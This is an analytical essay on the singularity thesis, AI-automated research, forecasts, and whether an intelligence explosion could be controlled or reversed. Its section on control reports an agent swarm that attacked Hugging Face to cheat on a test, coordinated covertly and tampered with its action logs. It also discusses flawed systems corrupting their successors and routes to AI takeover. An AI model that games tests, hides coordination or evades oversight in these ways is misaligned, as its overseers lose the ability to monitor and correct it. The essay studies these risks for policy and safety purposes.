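| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
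| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025 the group replaced its model, which moved the central date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before then. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of software research, and a bug had inflated AI's contribution. Another year came from accounting for the chips that experiments need. The new model also made runaway progress less likely. Once AI did all the research, better research judgement alone made progress accelerate in only 38 per cent of the simulations.

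The dates then moved closer again. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited faster-than-expected progress in coding agents. The biggest change followed METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

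Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but these dates are too unstable to treat as precise. A correction to the equations moved them by years, and so did a single report about one company. The November 2026 milestone is also easier to reach than the original one. The 2025 definition required a superhuman AI researcher to work 30 times as fast as the best human, with 30 times as many copies running as the company had researchers. The November 2026 definition required only that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI.

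### The scenario against events

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It judged the scenario right about coding automation in early 2026, but wrong that China would have merged its AI projects by August. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be secure against criminal hackers and insiders, but the group doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI are yet secure against their own AI agents. The scenario's largest numerical error was overestimating how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

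The overall pace combines very different measures. Second Thoughts objected that the group's earlier estimate of 65 per cent mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's contribution to research was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. Revenue at leading AI companies was at 80 per cent of the prediction but later exceeded it.

AI's contribution to research matters most for a runaway. It seemed far behind the scenario in the spring and ahead of it in November. Some of that change was probably real, but much of it may come from how hard the contribution is to measure. The scenario's central claim is still untested because its superhuman coder isn't due until March 2027.

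### Odds of an acceleration

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events in general, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration. This meant that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

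The forecasters then had to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, but the experts' stayed at about 20 per cent. Both groups thought that AI could pass this test without tripling the speed of research.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the effects on society. The survey covered four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. For each event, the experts' median probability was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but a gap remained. The sample was tiny, and METR did not choose the experts to represent the field.

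Progress in late 2026 could already be close to the pilot's threshold. The best models' ECI scores began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic has since nearly doubled its own pace. If the whole industry matched Anthropic, and ECI points tracked effective compute, progress would be more than three times as fast as in 2022–2024. Both conditions are uncertain, and the pace would have to last for two years to meet the threshold.

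Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gave much higher odds for a related event, putting the chance at 60 per cent or more that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he put the chance at 30 per cent for 2027. He did not expect it in 2026, though he thought a demonstration with a weaker model might come within a year or two.

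Clark argued that most AI research is unglamorous engineering, which AI does increasingly well. On a test of reproducing published results, the best score rose from about 21 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. When AI systems tried to improve small language models by further training, the models scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions that human experts had trained. Clark conceded that AI could not yet produce radical new ideas, and expected progress to be slower without them. The event he forecast could therefore happen without an intelligence explosion if the returns to research were too low.

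After METR's November report, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed progress.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
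| Continue the rise in how much each ECI point helps research | July or December 2027 |
| Continue the trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Continue the trend in staff's reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods rely on recent data from Anthropic. The February date also comes from a model that had given the speed-up a very low probability. When the group kept only simulations that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model gave a later date.

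Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. He reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, a striking change from his earlier expectation that world output would double over four years before it doubled in a single year.

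### What researchers said when asked

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that all but two said such automation could lead to an intelligence explosion. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

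Saying that something could happen is compatible with thinking it improbable, and these were loosely structured interviews with a small group. A 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues asked for a likelihood. It drew answers from 352 machine-learning researchers, each of whom received only some of the questions. One described the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. It asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct:

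- 12 per cent said quite likely
- 17 per cent said likely
- 21 per cent said about even
- 24 per cent said unlikely
- 26 per cent said quite unlikely

Half the field therefore gave the argument at least an even chance of being correct. But these answers predate modern language models.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. If machines can do a job better than people, it should be possible to automate it, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

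### Gradual and sceptical forecasts

Some sceptical forecasts will take decades to check, such as Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast that transformative AI won't arrive before 2045, or Jones and Tonetti's scenario of slow growth until 2075. Other cautious forecasts can be checked sooner. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts also expect the largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, up from 36 in 2024. This growth of about 17 per cent a year is fast for an energy-intensive industry but far from explosive.

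Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the most detailed sceptical numbers. It compares the AI 2027 scenario with data on how Google and OpenAI use AI in their own work. AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google, or 16 minutes at OpenAI after Naam adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The scenario's figure was more than a hundred times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend implied.

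This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how much research AI can do alone. A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings. It would delay the scenario by two and a half years if the length of real tasks AI can complete grew as fast as in METR's tests, and by more if Naam is right that it grows more slowly. But AI can speed up research without handling long tasks alone, as METR found at Anthropic, whose data Naam could not use.

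### What the record can support

Forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The eight-hour software forecasts may also have set the date too late, because Naam's comparison implies a benchmark figure of about nine hours for OpenAI's systems, though this is an extrapolation. Greenblatt says in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that several models in a row exceeded his expectations.

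Bolder forecasters have done better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that the first four years of Kokotajlo's essay forecasting events up to 2026 read like a slightly garbled but reasonable history. Anthropic's boldest forecast is harder to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company as expecting AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027. AI has reached that standard in mathematics, but it still can't lead the most important parts of Anthropic's research.

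There is less evidence on economic forecasts, and it is mixed. AI companies' revenue has exceeded even AI 2027's prediction. But developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much AI would help them, and most executives surveyed in 2026 had seen no effect on productivity. Forecasters may have underestimated how much people would pay for AI and overestimated how soon it would change their output.

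Correctly predicting benchmark scores doesn't validate a forecast of a runaway, because scores can rise quickly while people keep adding chips, data and researchers, and a runaway would not need people to add them. Suppose one theory predicts a self-sustaining explosion and another predicts fast progress with a feedback loop that never becomes self-sustaining. If the benchmark scores of 2026 were 80 per cent likely under both theories, seeing those scores doesn't change the odds between the two. The scores are evidence only against theories that predicted slow progress.

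A good record is still a reason to listen to a forecaster. But after several years of rapid progress, the people who expected the fastest progress will have the best records, even if their theory of self-improvement is mistaken. Likewise, a sceptic who underestimated AI's mathematical ability could still be right that each round of self-improvement will bring smaller gains than the last.

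## Whether an acceleration would be uncontrollable and irreversible

Researchers can use growth models to estimate how fast AI might improve, but the singularity thesis also includes the claim that people could neither control nor reverse the change. "Control" and "reverse" each have at least three meanings.

| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable | No one can slow the process | Rival companies would all like to slow down, but none will do so alone |
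| Uncontrollable | No one can understand it in time to steer it | A new model replaces the last one before anyone has finished testing it |
| Uncontrollable | AI systems act against human direction | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face to cheat on a test |
| Irreversible | No one can unlearn the knowledge | A much more efficient training method becomes public |
| Irreversible | Dependence makes retreat too costly | A country considers giving up electricity |
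| Irreversible | Power passes to an actor that no one can remove | A state, a company or an AI system gains a decisive military lead |

People could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because competition could push the owners to go faster than any of them wanted. A system that disobeys can also still be stopped, as when OpenAI lost control of its agents but could still shut them down.

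### How speed could weaken control

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives several reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. One is that it would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's response.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give an example from biology of how defence could lag behind attack. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of software, so the gap might be smaller.

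Ord also warns that a single flawed system could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Human researchers might catch this, but Chan and colleagues point out that people who do less of the research lose the opportunity and expertise to find problems. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

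The Hugging Face attack shows how AI systems might evade oversight. Roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused any harm. These cases are good evidence that AI systems sometimes act against human direction, but not that people can no longer stop them.

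Larger jumps between models would also take away the chance to learn from moderately powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack by OpenAI's swarm did little damage and gave people a warning. If OpenAI had jumped straight to the more powerful swarm, people would have had no warning before the disaster.

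Finally, faster progress widens the gap between a leader and its rivals. If the leader's research becomes ten times as fast, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks on states, companies and branches of government work only while no actor can vastly outthink the others. A rival that expected to fall so far behind might attack first.

These dangers all depend on protective work lagging behind, but none requires growth to reach infinity or even to keep accelerating. Whether protective work lags depends partly on people's choices. Companies could assign more of their AI researchers to safety, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could also provide better tools for coordination and government.

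### The closing window

Chan and colleagues warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They calculate that if AI did all the research, the returns stayed at the central historical estimates and there were no other bottleneck, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 18 months. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

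They conclude that governments have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Their proposals include compulsory reporting on how far companies have automated their research, ways to pause particular AI workloads in data centres, and isolated networks for the riskiest tests.

Deciding when to activate such measures would be hard. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle their disagreements. A government could act too late if it waits for proof, but it would often stop useful work needlessly if it reacted to every burst of progress. The Washington think tank IFP wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, which is about half a day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter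 rate. Part of the money would go toward improving the center's understanding of automated AI research.

Even a gradual takeoff might not preserve people's chance to intervene. Christiano, who long expected a gradual takeoff, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

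### Why competitors keep going

Vinge argued in 1993 that even if every government feared the singularity, the advantages of automation were so great that banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. In January 2026, according to Quartz, Amodei similarly wrote that the prize was too great to trust anyone in the race to slow down.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of such a race between two players. Whether they pause depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In some cases both race, and in others both pause. In one case the leader pauses while the other sprints to catch up, and the sprint ends when the trailing player fears catastrophe more, not when chips run short. The model is simple, but it shows that a race can depend on the players' beliefs,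 which evidence can change.

### What people can still switch off

Large-scale AI research needs chips, electricity and money, and governments and companies can withhold all three. Local opposition has already stopped some American data-centre projects. Even if AI research could sustain its own acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues think political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow deployment.

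The clearest example of government power came in June 2026, when White House export controls shut down two of Anthropic's leading models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They were still unavailable a week later, according to thezvi's *AI #173*. The government cited a way around Fable's safeguards, which thezvi says amounted to asking the model to fix faulty code. If he is right, officials could stop a leading AI system but didn't understand it well enough to use that power sensibly.

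Taking a product off the market is also easier than stopping research, and a self-improving system does not need customers in its early stages. Chan and colleagues note that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before outsiders noticed.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to keep control of AI, and they think controlling it will make up a growing share of human work. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their view fits the present, when people still start training runs and decide what to release, but it is less reassuring about a future in which those people can no longer follow the research they approve.

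States have restrained dangerous technologies before. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. The later SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. The New Indian Express points out that satellites cannot measure AI self-improvement, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

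Limits on the size of training runs would miss some progress too, since Anthropic's best models of 2026 needed only fairly small runs. But running millions of AI researchers would take an enormous number of chips. Governments could probably find the buildings that held those chips, but they would need inspectors inside to know what the chips were doing.

### The attempted slowdown of 2026

In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called for such inspectors. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He now argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making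 AI act as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

His rivals responded quickly. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Altman promised to admit evaluators, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis approved of the direction but said the details needed work. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) adds that Hassabis had already proposed an industry body to test leading models before release. More than 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

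The law is one obstacle to acting on this agreement, because competitors who jointly limit their output may be running a cartel. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that costly rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks regulation can change the course of AI, but he doesn't want the industry to set its own pace. These are good reasons for public authorities to make the rules, though Chan and colleagues warn that a government could also abuse the rules by slowing every company except its favourite.

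President Trump showed little interest in slowing AI down. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed more data centres, according to *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026). In December, according to Reuters, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Audits could help people understand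 what is happening, but they don't limit how fast it happens.

China's first response was hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development". The US and Chinese governments have still taken some small steps towards cooperation. The White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and after talks in November Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

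Anthropic's research didn't visibly slow at first. Chan and Huamani note that Amodei published his essay midway through the METR assessment that found the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in late November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

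Anthropic also took two steps by itself. It delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's two steps. It objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run, so outsiders cannot confirm the delay. Embedded evaluators could check such claims in future if they were free to publish what they found.

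### Whether an explosion would happen anyway

Noah Smith thinks most of this effort is beside the point. He argues on Noahpinion that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen. Halving the pace of progress would only delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He believes that frightened governments could slow AI but never stop it completely, and that an explosion would immediately outpace alignment research.

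A compulsory wait between models would slow an explosion far more than it would slow today's progress, whereas halving the pace would slow both in the same proportion. If a round of improvement now takes six months, a 90-day wait would make it about 50% longer. If an explosion shortened the rounds to a week each, the same wait would make them about 14 times as long. The wait would also stop the length of a round from falling towards zero, which would have to happen for growth to reach infinity in a finite time. Growth could still be very fast, because four rounds a year that each doubled AI's ability would multiply it by 16.

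A delay could also affect the outcome of an intelligence explosion. Smith expects superintelligent AI to determine its own alignment, but its goals would depend partly on the systems that built it. If one flawed system can corrupt all its successors, spending two years making the first automated researchers trustworthy could have lasting benefits.

Smith's case is much stronger on enforcement. A waiting rule works only if everyone with enough chips obeys it, and a single country that broke it could overtake all the others. No existing agreement would prevent that. But Smith goes too far in concluding that this will happen, since he shows only that no one has yet found a way to prevent it. Control also depends on how many actors could start an explosion. Two governments could restrain a technology that needs a few giant data centres much more easily than one that runs on an ordinary computer.

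Smith also argues that steady progress might be just as dangerous as an intelligence explosion, since even without an explosion, AI went from struggling with arithmetic to solving famous mathematical problems in about three years.

### Slow changes that last and fast ones that stop

A gradual acceleration could be permanent. Suppose a tax office hands a tenth of its work to AI every year and doesn't replace the people who did it. There is no crisis in any one year, but after ten years nobody at the office can do the job without AI. A software company that had replaced its engineers with AI would be just as dependent.

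Gradual automation could also make political power harder to take back. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and clerks who could refuse to cooperate. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the main functions of a state would reduce the number of people whose consent a government needs. In *AI #196*, thezvi describes a growing debate over whether people can build very powerful AI without handing power to it. A slow handover would give people more time to object, but each step might look sensible and make the next one harder to refuse.

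Even a fast acceleration might be fairly easy to halt in its first months, when it would depend on the data centres of one or two companies. Cutting the power would stop the research, but people would still know the methods the AI had discovered.

People would lose the chance to halt a fast acceleration once the AI could run on computers its owners didn't control, or once the only people able to switch it off had too much to gain from leaving it on. How soon that happened would depend on security and politics as well as the speed of progress.

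## What a sceptic would have to show

The singularity thesis requires several claims to be true, so a sceptic needs to refute only one of them. AI might not improve itself fast enough, the rest of technology might not keep up, or people might keep the process under control. Thorstad is right that a single bottleneck is enough to slow self-improvement, but it defeats the thesis only if it outlasts every attempt to get round it. A shortage of chips that holds up research for two years only delays a singularity.

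### Three aims

A sceptic may want to prove the thesis false, to show that it is improbable, or to show only that nobody yet has good reason to believe it.

To prove that human-level AI won't lead to a singularity, a sceptic would need something like a ceiling on intelligence just above the human level, and nobody has found one. To show that a singularity is improbable, a sceptic needs grounds for assigning a low probability to one of the steps towards it or to the whole sequence. Showing that belief in a singularity is unwarranted is easiest, because it only requires finding flaws in the advocates' arguments. But refuting those arguments wouldn't show that a singularity won't happen, just as refuting every argument for life on a distant planet wouldn't show that the planet is lifeless.

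Thorstad moves between all three aims in his paper. He says his objections don't make an intelligence explosion physically impossible, and his replies to Chalmers and Bostrom show mainly that their arguments are too weak. Yet he also writes that "the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial". Weak arguments for a claim are grounds for calling it false, or even unlikely, only if it was improbable to begin with.

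### What counts as the ordinary case

Thorstad gets that premise from the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, which is its probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. He counts the claim of sustained accelerating growth as extraordinary.

The conclusion someone should draw from evidence depends heavily on the probability they started with. Suppose some evidence is 20 times as likely if the thesis is true as if it is false. Someone who started at 1 per cent should then move to about 17 per cent, while someone who started at 20 per cent should move to about 83 per cent.

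One way to choose a starting point is to ask how often similar things have happened. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* looks back over the Earth's whole history and points out that no recursive process has ever spiralled completely out of control, because each met some limit. This is weak evidence, since people could exist only on a planet where no such process had destroyed the conditions for life. A process can also transform the world before it meets its limit, as photosynthetic bacteria did when they oxygenated the atmosphere.

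Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts the maxim but denies that transformative AI in the next few decades is as extraordinary a claim as it sounds. Economic growth has sped up before, which gives him some support. But he defends a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. AI could bring a very different future without being as far above people as people are above mice, so both writers could be right.

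The thesis also starts from human-level AI, which is unlike any earlier technology. The closest precedent is Kremer's loop between people and ideas, which accelerated growth for thousands of years and then stopped. One precedent can't justify either a very low or a high starting probability, so advocates need less evidence to satisfy the maxim than Thorstad suggests.

A sceptic who denies that AI is speeding up AI research now has to account for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment is much weaker evidence that the acceleration will continue through many doublings. Thorstad dismissed Chalmers's example of Turing because it sampled growth at one moment, and evidence from a single year at one company has the same weakness.

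Early measurements can't confirm an explosion, but Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that sceptics can't use them to rule one out either without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Weak returns at one stage can give way to much stronger ones later. A feedback loop that can't sustain itself today is therefore only limited evidence against an explosion.

Much of the relevant information is also secret, including most of the evidence behind METR's estimate. A sceptic can't answer evidence that nobody outside the company is allowed to see, so the burden of proof on those points should stay with the people who hold the data.

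### Multiplying the odds

Sceptics often multiply probabilities to show that a long series of steps is unlikely to be completed. For example, if each of the five steps after human-level AI has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and the steps are independent, the chance of all five is about 33 per cent.

But the steps may be correlated. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that AI proves good at getting round obstacles of every kind, in which case each step is 95 per cent likely. If it doesn't, each step is only 45 per cent likely. Every step still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all five is now about 55 per cent. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80 per cent.

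Success at an early step could also make a later one less likely, for example if a visible explosion frightened governments into taking control. In the extreme case, each step fails in a different fifth of possible futures, so all five never happen together. The 33 per cent figure is correct regardless of how the steps are connected only if each 80 per cent already assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

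The answer also depends on how many steps someone divides the story into. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give a combined probability of only 11 per cent, even if they describe the same events as the original five.

Some steps in the argument can hold in more than one way, which makes them harder to refute. If Forethought's rough odds for the software, chip-technology and chip-production loops were independent, the chance that at least one loop could sustain itself would be about 97 per cent. If they were fully correlated, it would be only 80 per cent, the figure for chip production alone. Correlation therefore makes an argument more likely to hold if it needs every step to succeed, but less likely if it needs only one.

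### A claim with fewer links

A claim is harder to refute when it depends on fewer steps. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes this approach by defending only the claim that AI would make rapid gains that matter for safety. Davidson and Houlden make a similar claim in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, where they estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

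Bottlenecks are a weaker objection to this kind of claim. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case where AI researchers and computing power are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83. Computing power then limits research, as sceptics say, but an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times as fast. To rule out a dangerous burst, a sceptic would have to show that σ is far below 1.

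Thorstad welcomes arguments about danger that don't rely on the singularity, but says they face three extra hurdles. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals and governments have time to react. If it is less powerful, proponents have to show how it could cause a catastrophe rather than a financial disaster. And if it is far off, safety research on today's systems may be useless, as work on the logic-based programs of earlier decades would be for modern AI. The point about catastrophe still has force, but the other two have less against arguments that expect rapid gains soon from descendants of current models.

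### What would decide each link

Both sides could say in advance what would change their minds.

| Disputed link | Would support a sceptic | Would tell against a sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI research sustains its own acceleration | AI does most of the research, and progress settles at a fixed multiple of its old pace | The pace keeps rising although staff and chips grow no faster |
| Research can continue without many more chips | Teams with plenty of AI researchers but no extra chips soon stall | Such teams keep finding large improvements |
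| Rounds of improvement keep getting shorter | The time from one model to the next stops falling | Rounds shrink from months to weeks without smaller gains |
| The wider world keeps up | Models improve for years while economic output follows its old trend | Output jumps in many industries within a few years |
| People can't slow the process | Leading companies slow down, inspectors confirm it, and no rival races past them | Companies promise to slow down but keep accelerating, or others overtake them |

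Even a sceptic who measures the right thing could be misled. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the usual estimate of λ/β, growth in efficiency divided by growth in research effort, is exact only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. Suppose the true ratio is 1.2 and effort has been tripling every year. If AI suddenly makes effort grow ninefold a year, efficiency at first grows no faster than before, so the estimate drops to 0.6. A sceptic could take this as evidence of a weak feedback loop just as an explosion was beginning.

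A measured loop strength above 1 could also be temporary. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. AI might make rapid gains of this kind and then run out of them, so the loop strength has to stay above 1 across many kinds of improvement.

Whether limited computing power would prevent an explosion depends partly on whether better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips is implausible if σ is below 1. But if doubling efficiency also halves the computing power each experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then grow together, and the condition for an explosion is again that λ is larger than β, whatever the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu's version with large experiments rules this out,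 because researchers in it must test their ideas at the scale of the leading models, and better algorithms raise that scale. A sceptic would have to show that researchers really do need tests at that growing scale.

To tell whether rounds are getting shorter, people should look at the generation time itself, because the doubling time can fall even when rounds stay the same length. If every round takes a month and ability grows twofold in the first, fourfold in the second and sixteenfold in the third, the doubling time falls from a month to about a week. To rule out an acceleration, a sceptic would therefore have to show both that rounds are not getting shorter and that the gain per round has stopped growing.

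Sceptics who expect the wider world to lag behind AI should set a deadline for judging their forecast. The benefits of electricity took 40 years to reach factories, so if any delay counts as confirmation, the forecast can't be proved wrong for decades.

It is too early to judge the slowdown because Amodei called for it midway through METR's assessment, as Chan and Huamani report. A lasting slowdown would show that people could control the process but, like Chalmers's defeaters, would not show what AI could have done otherwise.

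### Experiments and data

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that existing data and assumptions are too shaky to show how much a million AI researchers, each better than any human, would speed up AI progress.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a trial in which research teams would get random amounts of labour and computing power. AI workers would suit it well, because a company can multiply them a hundredfold. The table shows how much total research effort would rise, calculated from the standard formula, if labour and computing power each made up half of research spending and the stock of chips for experiments stayed fixed.

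| AI labour multiplied by | Effort if σ is 0.5 | Effort if σ is 1 | Effort if σ is 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 100 | 2 times | 10 times | 35 times |

Doubling the size of a team would produce nearly the same results whether the sceptic or the advocate was right, but increasing it a hundredfold would produce clearly different ones. The experimenters would have to count the chips that run the AI workers separately from those that run experiments. They would also need to wait long enough to see whether early gains lasted.

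Another experiment would randomly assign researchers either a company's newest model or its previous one. Earlier trials ran into trouble because programmers no longer want to work without AI, but in this one everyone would have it. The experiment would measure how much research effort rises per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the number missing from Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. For the loop to sustain itself, the rise must be at least 15 per cent per point.

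Cunningham and colleagues also ask AI companies to publish:

- the computing power used to train models since 2024, from which outsiders could estimate algorithmic progress
- research spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers
- the share of technical advances that AI produced

Spending on AI researchers could be especially informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the missing number roughly equals that spending's share of the research budget, multiplied by how many extra copies of a model a one-point gain in ability is worth. Older estimates imply that one point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If returns to research are 1, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 per cent threshold. If returns are 2, a quarter to a half would be enough. These ranges are rough because the estimates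 combine two studies of different tasks and older models. No company publishes the share of its research budget that it currently spends on running AI researchers.

McCandlish's worry about handing other developers a road map is a good argument for hiding methods, but a much less convincing one for hiding broad spending shares, because competitors would learn little from those about how to build a better model.

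### Precaution without belief

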